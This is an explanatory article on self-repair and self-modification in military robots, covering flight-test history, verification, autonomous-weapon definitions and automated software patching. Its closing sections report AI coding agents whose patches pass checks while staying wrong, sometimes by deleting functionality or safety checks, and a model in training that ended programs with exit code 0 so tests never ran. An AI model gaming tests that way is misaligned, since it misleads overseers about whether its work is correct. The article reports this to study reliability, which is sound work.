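# Self-repair and self-modification in military robots: safety, verification and control

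## Which changes count as self-repair and self-modification

Military robots are uncrewed vehicles that armed forces steer from a distance or that steer themselves for part of a mission. They carry supplies, bring back the wounded, clear explosives and, increasingly, fire weapons. They also break down, and their software may need changing long after they enter service. Some can now work around a dead motor without human help, and some have a program on board that can alter the settings or learned behaviour of another program. Armed forces must therefore decide which of these changes a fielded system (one in operational use rather than in testing, exercises or experiments) may make without a person approving each one.

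*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an action north of Dobropillya, in Donetsk Oblast, in which operators used three aerial drones and two ground vehicles armed with large-calibre machine guns, all remotely controlled, to kill a five-man Russian squad. Suppose a similar ground robot, with more software on board, loses radio contact. It has four wheels, each driven by its own motor, and cameras whose software finds ground the robot can cross and marks possible targets for the gun. One motor stops. The same afternoon it starts to snow, and the camera software begins to mistake a filled-in ditch for flat ground and a farm trailer for a military truck.

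In self-repair, a robot restores function lost to damage or a fault by switching parts, redistributing work among them or physically mending itself. In self-modification, a robot changes its own code, settings or learned model without a person writing that particular change. The two overlap because a robot may compensate for a dead motor by changing its settings. Researchers also use "self-repair" more loosely. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), which concerns robots whose control programs come from a language model, uses it to mean a second attempt at a program that failed, which is self-modification by the definitions above.

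### A ladder of changes

The robot's options fall into six levels, ordered roughly by how far each takes the robot from its approved configuration. That configuration is the exact combination of hardware, code, settings and learned model that testers tried and an authority approved.

At the lowest level, the robot switches to a spare part. If the fault is in the electronics that power the motor, and the designers fitted a second set, the robot switches to it and drives on as before. A second camera would likewise compensate for a cracked lens, though it would not help in snow.

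If the motor itself has failed, the robot can shift its work to the remaining parts. A four-wheeled robot can drive with its other three wheels, using a stored fallback pattern or finding one by trial and error, but it is slower and needs more room to turn. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop of 30 specialists, counts this as robustness, which it defines as continuing to function after a fault or a wrong input, possibly with a lower level of service.

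The third rung is adjusting settings within a preset range, such as sending more current to the three good motors, lengthening a camera exposure, or lowering the score at which the software reports a target. This is self-modification because no person chose the particular value, but it is a mild kind, since people set the limits and could test the robot at them. A language model can make these adjustments. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025), a review, cites a controller by Zahedifar and colleagues in which a language model retuned a two-link robot arm after sudden changes in its dynamics and succeeded every time. The review also warns that language models sometimes propose unstable actions and incorrect fixes when they have too little context.

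The fourth rung is installing an update that people wrote and approved. A robot that is out of contact can install only what is already on board, such as a winter version of the camera software that its unit loaded before departure. This rung fits a little awkwardly because an update may change every line of the old code, which no setting can do, but it is not self-modification, since people wrote the new code.

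On the fifth rung, the robot retrains a learned model on board, which is called in-field learning. It collects pictures of the snowy field and adjusts its recognition software until it can recognize the ditch again, and no person has seen the result.

At the highest level, the robot writes new code, such as a steering routine for three wheels or a filter that removes snowflakes from its images. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that language models began by assembling short programs from ready-made movements. Later systems revise their plans or programs when a step fails, and some store the code that worked in a library for later tasks. A few research systems now run the whole loop themselves. One of them, ENPIRE, works on physical hardware and revises its programs using its own logs. Some of the evidence at this level still comes from simulation. *Rethinking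 Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* covers only simulated handling tasks, in which the programs had privileged information about the scene.

The distinction between retraining a robot and reprogramming it is starting to blur. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) reports on a language model that repaired a robot's learned model by deliberately changing a few of the learned model's internal numbers, much as a programmer changes lines of code. The best run changed 65 rows of the table that represents words for the robot, and success on the affected instructions rose from 74.3% to 87.5%. The work does not establish that this method works on physical robots. Outside robotics, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited itself and repaired a damaged copy of itself. No person wrote these edits, which matters more than whether they are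 called retraining or programming.

### What the tests covered

A robot goes through verification and validation (V&V) before it is fielded. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the intended use. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* explains that many specifications have an assumption and a guarantee: if certain things hold, the system will behave in a certain way. For the example robot, one guarantee might be that it stops within five metres, on the assumption that all four motors work and the slope is below some limit. If a motor fails, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies. The robot may still stop within five metres, but nobody has checked, unless the designers foresaw the loss and had the robot tested with three working motors too.

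Regression testing means repeating tests after a change to check whether anything that worked before is now broken. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* gives a small example. Besides the instructions that the weight edit was meant to fix, it covers 430 that the edit was not supposed to affect, and none of their outcomes changed. A robot alone in the field could run stored cases like these against a new model, but it could hardly repeat a live-fire trial.

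A learned model is software whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a training process sets from examples. Developers can freeze the weights after training, so that the model in the field is the one testers examined, or let training continue, in which case the model in the field gradually diverges from the tested version.

A robot's behaviour can change after deployment even if its trained parts stay frozen. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes software agents that change their behaviour by adding to their plans and skill libraries, without changing their weights. One of them, Voyager, learned to play Minecraft this way. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot version meant for defence and other critical work. The parts that perceive, reason and act are frozen when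 the robot leaves the laboratory, but each time a known skill succeeds in a slightly unfamiliar situation, the robot adds a record to a separate memory, with no operator labelling it. In the paper's tests, this raised the success rate of actions from 74.0% to 87.9%. The lead authors work for Skylark Labs, the company behind the system's training data, so the figure needs an independent check. An official who asked only whether the trained parts were frozen would not learn that the robot's behaviour changes as it works.

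### Three questions for every change

A change's rung is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. New code that tidies the robot's log files is fairly harmless, but a small change to the score at which it reports a target could get someone killed. It is more useful to sort changes by who wrote them, who approved them, and whether they affect a safety-critical function, meaning one whose failure could kill, injure or cause serious damage, such as target selection, weapon release or emergency stop.

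Two changes that a robot makes within the same hour may differ in who wrote them, who approved them and what they affect. If a wheel drive fails and switches to its spare electronics, the robot is using a changeover that its designers wrote and that the approving authority accepted along with the robot. The switch restores the drive to its previous state. If the robot rewrites its target recogniser because of snow, the new version was written by software and approved by nobody, and it helps determine what the gun points at.

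| Change | On the example robot | Who wrote it | Who approved it | Safety-critical function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare part | Second set of motor electronics takes over | Designers | Authority, before deployment | Rarely |
| Redistributed work | Three wheels pull for four | Designers, or software on board if it finds the pattern itself | Authority, if the tests included three wheels | Yes, if the motors also brake |
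| Settings within a range | Longer exposure, lower target score | People set the range, software picks the value | Authority approved the range | Exposure perhaps, target score yes |
| Update written by people | Winter camera software from storage | Programmers | Authority, before the mission | Yes, if targeting uses the cameras |
| Retraining on board | New model from pictures of snow | Software on board | Nobody, or the software's own checks | Yes, if targeting uses the cameras |
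| New code | New steering routine or image filter | Software on board | Nobody, or the software's own checks | Depends on what uses the code |

The last column depends on everything that relies on the changed part, which can be more than the part's name suggests. If the drive motors also do the braking, driving on three wheels affects the emergency stop. Because the same camera software serves both steering and targeting, retraining it to recognise a ditch also changes how it recognises a truck.

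"The software's own checks" deserves some suspicion as an answer to the second question. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* also describes thirteen searches for repairs to other failures. Twelve ended with the proposed edits rejected, which is reassuring. The thirteenth ended with an edit accepted, but the improvement did not hold up in a confirming test. A robot out of contact, with no confirming test after the first check, would still be running that edit.

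### Self-modification in the definition of autonomous weapons

Governments and scholars have argued for over a decade about what an autonomous weapon is. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted standard for calling a weapon fully autonomous, and that most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum. The most cited definition, from the US Department of Defense, is a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that this wording has hardly changed since 2012.

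Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated 3 November, find that definition too broad to be much use alone, since it covers landmines and missile interceptors, but they find narrower ones worse. They mainly criticize a 2022 definition by Taddeo and Blanchard, under which an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states and may also be able to change the rules that govern those states. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that learns in the field almost certainly cannot go through the testing that lawful use requires. Including self-modification in the definition would therefore make every autonomous weapon illegal by definition, before any debate about its legality.

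Lundgren and Wood propose a short base definition, to which users add modules as needed. It covers machine-based weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time, "if properly functioning", so a robot whose cameras are not working properly still counts. One of the first modules they recommend states how autonomous the system is, which internal states it can change, and whether it can "add to, rewrite, or otherwise modify its own programming, approaches, or goals". Another lists which functions are autonomous, from finding a target to engaging it, which is close to the third question above. Lawmakers could then single out weapons that learn in the field, which Lundgren and Wood think are likely illegal to use and worth banning in advance.

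Treating self-modification as a separate dimension seems right. The robots at Dobropillya had people at the controls, so they would not count as autonomous weapons under the US definition, but such a robot could retrain its target recogniser overnight and still fall outside that definition. A landmine does count, although it can't modify itself. The draft is less careful elsewhere. Its sample definition reduces the whole first module to "autonomy of level n", a single number that loses this distinction. Read literally, its legal verdict also condemns any weapon that can change its internal states by itself, including a robot that switches to spare motor electronics, which Lundgren and Wood can hardly mean. Their reasoning about testing applies from the fifth rung upward and rests on law and definitions, not on trials of any system.

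### The case for permission and the case against

Letting a robot change itself without asking first is most attractive where no person can reach it. Ukraine's armed ground robots depend heavily on Starlink satellite terminals, and Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that the system is "not impervious" to jamming. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* cites Ukrainian soldiers who reported that one robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without operator intervention, along a route they had scanned beforehand. If such a robot needed permission for every change, a motor failure while the link was down could end the mission.

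Damage far from help is a similar case. Ukrainian officers claimed that one remote-controlled robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*). The robot had to leave its position each time to reach its maintenance team, which worked more than two miles behind the front (LBC, *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks*), so it could not have reached them if damage had stopped it from driving.

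The third argument is that the enemy adapts too fast for people to keep up. If the enemy changed methods within days, that would be a strong reason to let robots retrain themselves, but the published estimates are mostly in weeks. CityNews' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026) cites a French parliamentary analysis that puts the average time to a countermeasure in Ukraine at six weeks. CEPA quotes the drone analyst Samuel Bendett, who gives a range of two weeks to three months. The former CIA director David Petraeus gives a shorter figure in Dagens' *Ukraine’s drone surge hits Russian forces and oil industry hard*, where he says Ukrainian software updates arrive in less than a week, but this describes how fast a defence industry can supply updates. If mechanics see a robot every 48 hours, they have about twenty chances in six weeks to install an update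 that people wrote and tested. The enemy's speed therefore supports the fourth rung better than the fifth, except for robots that nobody can visit or contact for weeks.

The first objection to permitting self-modification is that it leads to untested behaviour. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own might suffer a system error and begin to act against its purpose, endangering friendly forces or civilians. He was speaking of autonomy in general, but self-modification adds errors that were not present during testing.

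Such changes can also cause an operator to lose control of the robot. An operator who regains the link after a day may find that the robot no longer responds as the manual describes. If the changes affected the software that handles a stop command, it may not respond at all. Engineers have not yet settled much simpler cases. The French Army runs a challenge in which people in a vehicle work with robots in the field, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists among its open questions what guarantees anyone can give that a robot will stop and warn its operator when it cannot find a way forward, or retrace its path when communication fails.

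## How a robot works around physical damage

A robot that loses a motor has to detect the fault, locate it, work out what it can still do, divide the work among the remaining parts, and tell its operator what it has lost. Engineers have done this most with aircraft, which can't stop for repairs in flight, so the best evidence comes from flight tests, although the calculations are easier to follow for ground robots.

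### From a dead motor to a warning

Fault detection usually starts from a model. Onboard software predicts how the robot should move under its current commands, and a lasting gap between prediction and measurement points to a fault. Suppose the four-wheeled robot from the previous section weighs 100 kg, each motor can push with up to 100 newtons (N), and the wheels sit half a metre to either side of the centreline. On level ground, ignoring friction, 60 N from each motor should accelerate the robot at 2.4 metres per second squared. If the left rear motor fails, the robot accelerates at only 1.8 metres per second squared and swings to the left, because the right side now pushes twice as hard as the left.

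The swing shows that the left side is weak, but the two left motors affect the robot's motion identically, so the software needs a current or speed sensor on each wheel to locate the fault. A patch of ice under one left wheel produces much the same swing as a weak motor. An extra 33 kg of cargo that nobody entered in the computer also cuts the acceleration to 1.8, though without the swing.

To work out what remains, engineers use the control allocation equation:

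τ = B u

Here τ is the list of forces that the controller demands, and u is the list of commands to the actuators, which are the motors on this robot and the moving surfaces on an aircraft. B, the effectiveness matrix, gives the contribution of each command to each force. For the example robot it has two rows and four columns:

| | Left front | Left rear | Right front | Right rear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
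| Forward push | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn to the left | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second row gives each wheel's distance from the centreline in metres, which is negative for wheels on the left because a push there turns the robot to the right. When the left rear motor fails completely, both numbers in its column become zero. If it loses only half its strength, they are halved. A jammed wheel is worse than a dead motor on a free wheel because the other motors also have to overcome its drag.

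A robot with two motors on each side needs 240 N to climb a slope. When all four motors work, each supplies 60 N. If one on the left fails, the other left motor can give at most 100 N. The robot can drive straight only if both sides push equally, so the two right motors must supply only 50 N each. Together, the three motors supply 200 N, so the robot can't climb the slope, even though its software has diagnosed the fault correctly and found the best possible split.

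Running all three working motors at full power would push the robot forward with 300 N, but would also turn it towards the dead motor with a torque of 50 newton-metres. Tyres resist turning to some extent, so a real robot might tolerate a small imbalance, though this can't be relied on in snow. If the other left motor also failed, the two remaining columns would be identical, and any forward push would also turn the robot.

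The warning to the operator is therefore important. If rolling resistance is ignored, a 100 kg robot can climb a slope of about 14 degrees with 240 N of force, but just under 12 degrees with 200 N. An operator who reads only "repair complete" may send the robot at the same slope again, when a message such as "maximum slope 11 degrees" would allow them to look for another route.

### What the flight tests found

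The US Air Force and NASA tried these steps on a modified F-15 fighter in 25 flights between December 1989 and April 1990. *The Story of Self-Repairing Flight Control Systems*, Tomayko's NASA history, describes a detector that compared the aircraft's accelerations with those of a model. A second module estimated how much effect each control surface still had. A "mixer" then spread the pilot's commands over all the surfaces, including damaged ones that still had some effect. A rectangle on the pilot's display showed which manoeuvres were still safe. NASA added it after pilots without such a cue lost control in the simulator.

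Software simulated the damage to the aircraft: control surfaces locked in place, or the loss of 50, 80 or 100 percent of the right stabilator, a tail surface that helps control both pitch and roll. The permitted altitudes were 15,000 to 25,000 feet, and the permitted speeds were half to nine-tenths of the speed of sound.

Diagnosis was the weak point. The detector noticed only 61% of the simulated failures, and only 25% on one flight. Tomayko reports that it was right whenever it sensed a failure, which is hard to reconcile with his own account of an incorrect detection on the second flight. Engineers attributed that error to wrong weight figures in the computer, combined with manoeuvres outside the system's operating range. Another wrong weight calculation, the same kind of problem that unrecorded cargo causes, turned up after the next flight.

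Redistribution worked better. The mixer compensated for a surface locked at two or four degrees but tended to fail at six. The nose bobbed as pilots tried to track a target, because the computer updated its corrections 20 times a second and precise control required 80. Pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The undamaged aircraft averaged 2, the damaged one 4 to 7, and the repaired one 4 to 5. The repair removed the worst handling problems, but pilots could easily tell the repaired aircraft from the undamaged one. Tomayko regards the concept as proved, which seems fair for the mixer but generous for the system as a whole, since a mixer can't compensate for a fault that the detector has missed.

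Boeing tried in simulation to extend the F-15 method to wing damage, but failed. Engineers describe an aircraft's motion with two matrices, A for how the airframe moves by itself and B for the effect of the controls. Losing a control surface mainly changes B, but losing a wing changes A as well. The failure was one reason engineers turned to neural networks, learned models that could keep re-estimating how the aircraft behaved.

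NASA put such a network on another F-15 and in 2006 let it learn in flight, changing how strongly the controls responded. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which software froze a stabilator in place. With the network learning, pitch response generally improved, but pilots encountered a tendency to oscillate in roll.

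The most dramatic results come from a small jet-powered model of the F/A-18 fighter, which flew without a pilot from take-off to landing. The contractor's account is Gavrilets (2008), *Damage Tolerant Flight Control Systems for Unmanned Aircraft*. In April 2007 the model ejected its right aileron, the hinged wing surface that controls roll, and landed by itself. FlightGlobal noted that this first demonstration covered only lateral control. In two flights in April 2008, the model ejected 41% and then 60% of its right wing and landed both times. The percentages refer to area moment, which gives more weight to area near the wing tip.

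Two layers of software controlled the aircraft. The first steered by holding the whole aircraft at whatever tilt kept it on its path, and it restored control within about a second. The second compared the aircraft's response with the expected response and strengthened the commands until the two matched, which took about a minute. In the 60% flight, this cut the typical roll error from 4.1 degrees to 2.4. When the team briefly switched off the first layer in flight, the aircraft banked to 90 degrees and lost height, which is good evidence that the software, rather than the airframe's own stability, was keeping it up.

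DARPA (2008), the US military research agency that paid for the programme, called the final touchdown "flawless". But in Gavrilets's simulations, which varied the wind and turbulence, the model survived every landing with 20% damage and only 90% of landings with 30% damage. He doesn't define the damage percentages, so they may not be comparable with those from the flights. If they are, favourable weather helped the aircraft land with 60% gone.

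### What destroyed the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. One of the three built had a control system that changed its own settings within a range, the third rung of the ladder in the previous section. That aircraft broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the crash the first and only fatal accident to an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. The control system had no damage to repair, but it used the same principle as the second layer on the F/A-18 model.

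The X-15's adaptive control system adjusted its gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move to correct a given error. The gain must be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but a high gain in dense air makes the aircraft shake. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised the gain until the surfaces began to tremble at the verge of instability, and was then meant to keep it there. The designers therefore did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics exactly in advance. But electrical noise could push the gain too low, and lost motion in the mechanical linkage could leave it too high.

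Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct Adams's flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The trouble began about a minute after launch, when a motor in an experiment on the wing started to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had tested the equipment for high altitude. Adams reported warning lights and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. Ground controllers told him he was looking "real good". The nose drifted sideways, and he probably misread an instrument that had two display modes. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

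The X-15 came out of the spin half a minute later, diving upside down. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive system began to swing the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, as fast as they could move. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when correcting one used up all their movement, none was left for the other. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

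The adaptive system contributed to the accident twice, although it did not start it. Barshi and colleagues say the system's design contributed by letting a fault in it interfere with the pilot's control, and they conclude that the system's oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. According to NASA, the original accident board also blamed the system for the break-up but put more weight on Adams, citing distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo. Barshi and colleagues find no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments, and they think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. Their account is more convincing because it explains why a trained pilot would have been struggling before the spin.

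The procedure called for Adams to switch the system off when he took manual control, and this would probably have prevented the oscillation. The evidence indicates that he forgot while under an extremely heavy workload. The operator of a damaged ground robot may be just as busy.

The adaptive control design for NASA's Space Launch System rocket borrows from the X-15, according to the agency's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

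### Robots that relearn or rebuild themselves

All these aircraft started with a model supplied by engineers. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. The robot moved its joints, recorded how its body tilted, and built several competing models of itself that fitted the data. It then chose a movement for which the models predicted different results, so that the outcome would rule some of them out. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and used it to find a new way of walking. In effect, it re-estimated the whole effectiveness matrix without a list of possible faults to choose from.

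*Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a six-legged robot that works around damage without diagnosing it. Before deployment, a simulation of the robot built a large map of gaits and predicted how well each would work. After damage, the robot tried a promising gait, measured how well it worked, updated its predictions for similar gaits, and tried another. It found a workable gait in under two minutes for each of five kinds of damage, including a missing leg. The same method worked for a robot arm with joints broken in 14 different ways.

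Skipping diagnosis avoids the F-15's main weakness, but a robot that finds a working gait without finding the fault can tell its operator only that it is walking again, not what broke or whether the damage is getting worse. Trial and error also means trying movements that may fail. A few falls are acceptable on a laboratory floor, but they are dangerous beside a casualty or when the robot is carrying a loaded gun.

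Unlike the previous two robots, which replaced no parts, the robots in *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder and colleagues, 2025) can take parts from their surroundings or from other robots. They were built at Columbia University from bar-shaped modules that lengthen, shorten and join at the ends by magnets, and that can assemble into larger shapes. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar, used it rather like a walking stick, and moved downhill more than 66.5% faster. In the equation, a new part adds a column to B, whereas damage only shrinks or removes one. A new part also gives the robot a body that testers may never have seen. The parts must be compatible, so these robots could not repair themselves with ordinary parts from a wrecked supply vehicle.

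Little of this has reached military service in the form its developers tested. The Air Force hoped to put the F-15 system into its next fighter, which became the F-22. According to Tomayko, the F-22 uses the system's basic principles but not the full system. DARPA said in 2008 that it hoped to put damage tolerance into an operational drone next. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins reaches new heights in UAV damage tolerance flight testing* describes later tests in which an aircraft landed after losing 80% of one wing, but these were still demonstrations at a proving ground. The self-modelling, relearning and part-swapping robots are all university projects. The Ukrainian machine-gun robot from the previous section relied on mechanics for repairs.

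### How a repair can go wrong

A wrong diagnosis can be a missed fault or a false alarm. If the example robot misses its dead motor, it keeps sending commands to a part that can't respond, and it veers left whenever it accelerates. If it mistakes ice for a dead motor and shuts down a good one, it drives straight but halves its usable force, from 400 N to 200 N. The false alarm is usually the safer mistake on level ground, but on a slope that takes 240 N to climb, it stops a healthy robot. Making the detector more sensitive would reduce missed faults but increase false alarms, so designers have to decide which error is worse for each function.

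Successful adaptation can also hide worsening damage. Suppose the robot needs 160 N on level ground, or 80 N from each side, and one of its two left motors can supply all 80 N on that side. If the other left motor gradually failed completely over several days, the robot would drive as straight as before, but the working motor would do twice the work and wear out faster. The operator would notice the failure only at the next steep slope, where the robot needs more force than one left motor can supply.

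During 65 X-15 flights, two lasting failures affected the adaptive system's performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Eight more electronic components failed with no effect in flight, and only maintenance technicians found them. NASA reasonably counted this as a strength, since duplicate channels exist to absorb such failures. But each hidden failure can leave the pilot with fewer spares than he thinks he has. Pilots were also uneasy about losing familiar cues, such as the change in trim that normally confirms that the landing gear has moved. A fairly simple remedy is for a robot's controller to record how hard it is compensating, a figure it already has, and warn the operator when that figure rises, even if the robot is still driving perfectly.

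The remaining danger is that the repaired machine operates outside the conditions in which it was tested. In 1983 an Israeli pilot lost almost the whole right wing of his F-15 in a collision but still landed it. Tomayko writes that engineers later calculated that he had a speed margin of only 20 knots either way. He touched down at 250 knots, about twice the usual speed, and his tailhook, which was built for slower landings, tore off when it caught the arresting wire.

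People may push such a machine too hard when it works well. The designers of the F-15 repair system made it disengage if the aircraft rolled faster than 200 degrees a second, because they believed no pilot would try that in a damaged aircraft. The test pilots complained loudly that the limit was too low. Tomayko takes this as a sign that they trusted the system, even though it had missed 39% of the simulated failures.

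A dead motor on the ground robot can invalidate its tested stopping distance and any safety monitor that relies on it. One response is to restrict what the machine does after its circumstances change. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of an uncrewed ship in conditions it was not designed for, such as other vessels moving faster than expected. The software recalculated the risk of a collision or near miss and identified the most dangerous situations. It then added a crash stop for these situations one at a time, up to four, until the ship met its safety requirements again. This worked in 14 of 20 cases. The study is a simplified simulation of an undamaged ship, but the method could apply to a robot that has lost a motor, provided that stopping is safe and the brakes still work.

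## How software can patch or retrain itself

A robot that works around a dead motor mostly changes a few numbers in a controller that people wrote. But the robot's software itself has to change if an enemy finds a flaw in its radio code, or if snow makes its camera software mistake a ditch for flat ground. Researchers have two ways to change it without a programmer: automatic program repair, which searches for new code, and in-field learning, which adjusts the weights of a learned model.

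### From a detected attack to an installed patch

Automatic program repair starts with evidence that something is wrong, such as a failed test, an input that crashes the program, or an attack that a monitor has caught. The repair software locates the fault, often by comparing failing runs of the program with successful ones. It then generates candidate patches, checks them, and either installs one that passes or offers it to a person.

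*Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, a system that patched running programs without their source code. It first recorded rules that always held while a program was in normal use, such as "this array index is never negative". When a monitor detected an attack, it shut the program down. ClearView then searched near the point of failure for rules that held in normal runs but broke under attack, and built patches that enforced them.

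One attack on the Firefox browser used a web page to make it compute a negative index, which pointed to memory the attacker had filled. ClearView's patch set the index to zero whenever it was negative, so Firefox fetched a valid object and kept running. ClearView monitored each patch after installing it and discarded any that failed to stop the attack or made the browser crash.

DARPA hired an outside team to use ten exploits to attack a copy of Firefox protected by ClearView. ClearView blocked all ten and patched Firefox against seven of them during the exercise, in an average of 4.9 minutes. Human maintainers took 28 days on average to develop and distribute such a fix. Perkins and colleagues later changed ClearView's configuration, which let it patch Firefox against two of the other three.

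With every ClearView monitor switched on, pages took three times as long to load. An attack also had to occur at least four times before ClearView had a working patch, and the browser shut down each time before that. Such shutdowns are a nuisance in a browser, but a robot whose driving software shuts down three times on a slope may be lost before the patch is ready. Perkins and colleagues recommend the approach for programs that can tolerate slightly wrong results, such as those that process sensor data. It seems suitable for a video feed that a person watches, but not for one used to aim a gun.

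### Why a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

GenProg, a well-known repair system of the same period, made random changes to C programs and favoured the variants that passed the most tests. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects. Qi (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the defects.

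Part of the problem was that many of the test scripts mistakenly ignored a program's output and checked only that it ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, so a program that did nothing could pass. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the patches gave the right output even on the tests that GenProg had used to accept them.

Of the 110 patches that actually passed, 104 only deleted functionality. Often only one test exercised the faulty feature, and removing the feature was the easiest way to pass it. In one image library, a badly written check for arithmetic overflow rejected valid files. GenProg removed the check, which reopened an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run their own code. Another patch made a web server refuse every request that submitted data.

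The same shortcut is possible in a robot's software. Suppose falling snow keeps triggering the emergency stop, so the robot fails a test that requires it to drive 50 metres through a snowfall. A patch that deletes the obstacle check would pass that test, and it would pass the whole suite unless another test puts a person in front of the robot.

Better tests blocked GenProg's bad patches but did not lead it to correct ones. Qi corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong, and once tests for those were added it produced none. These findings are hard to dispute because each incorrect GenProg patch fails a specific test case. The criticism doesn't apply to the whole field, since the same thesis credits ClearView with nine successful patches out of ten, at least four of them fully correct.

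### The DARPA competitions

In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven machines attacked and defended software with no human help. The winner, Mayhem, earned its developers two million dollars. Patching lost points because a program went offline for a round while its replacement was installed, and a slow or broken replacement lost more. A machine could therefore lose points by fixing a flaw that nobody was attacking. The software was custom-made for the contest and ran on a special operating system, so the result is weak evidence of how such machines would handle ordinary programs.

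The successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source programs and gave the teams access to large language models. In the August 2025 final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, or 68% of the total, up from 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for those. In *SoK*, an analysis of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

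DARPA gives the cost as about $152 per task. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by the runner-up, Trail of Bits, shows that a "task" could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists or an assessment of a bug report. Total spending was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw patched. That overstates what one good system would need, since seven teams were duplicating each other's work, but it is probably closer to the real cost of a patch than $152 is.

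The teams varied widely in how often their patches were correct. Zhang and colleagues put the accuracy of the winner, Team Atlanta, at 83.8% and that of Trail of Bits at 79.2%. Two other teams scored 31.7% and 23.3%. One reached 100%, partly because it filtered its patches strictly and tested each patched program with random inputs for five minutes. The reliability of the systems themselves also mattered, as the second- and third-placed ones stopped working partway through the contest.

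The failures resemble GenProg's but are subtler. Zhang and colleagues also gave the contest's flaws to Claude Code, a general coding assistant, using a model from early 2025. Human reviewers found that 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some replaced an infinite loop with an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions. Another wrong patch, for an image library, stopped a crash but gave pixels along edges the wrong colours. On a robot, that patch would leave the camera running but alter the pictures sent to the recognition software.

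### How reliable AI-written patches were in 2026

Models have improved since then. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.6 Sol model passed 97.3% of the tasks in an existing set of 300 on the simplest measure, which requires only that a patched program survive the one input that had made it crash. Most of the patches (81%) changed code on the path that led to the crash, whether or not the mistake was there.

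Shen and colleagues therefore built a harder set of 213 tasks in which the real mistake lies elsewhere. The best three of 11 agents still passed more than 97% when the check was a single crashing input. When the researchers added more inputs that exploited the same flaw, the pass rate fell to between 75% and 82%. When they also required the program to behave properly on harmless inputs, the pass rate fell to about half. Every agent failed on the same 67 tasks, and a larger budget didn't help.

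The figure of about half is probably too pessimistic for everyday bugs, because the set deliberately leaves out flaws whose fix lies next to the crash. But these agents start with a crash they can reproduce, and a robot that misbehaves once in a snowstorm may not have one. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reports that only 24.8% of security patches in Java were fully correct, though the two results aren't directly comparable because they cover different languages and tasks. More worryingly, 10.3% of the Java patches passed all functional tests but left the program open to attack. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), which includes older models such as GPT-4o and is based on a manual inspection of 212 code changes, likewise finds that a high pass rate doesn't guarantee correct code.

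*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) recounts an incident, first reported by Baker and colleagues, in which a model in training had to make a set of tests pass and learned to end the program with exit code 0 before they could run. GenProg had found the same loophole by random search, but a capable model can look for it deliberately.

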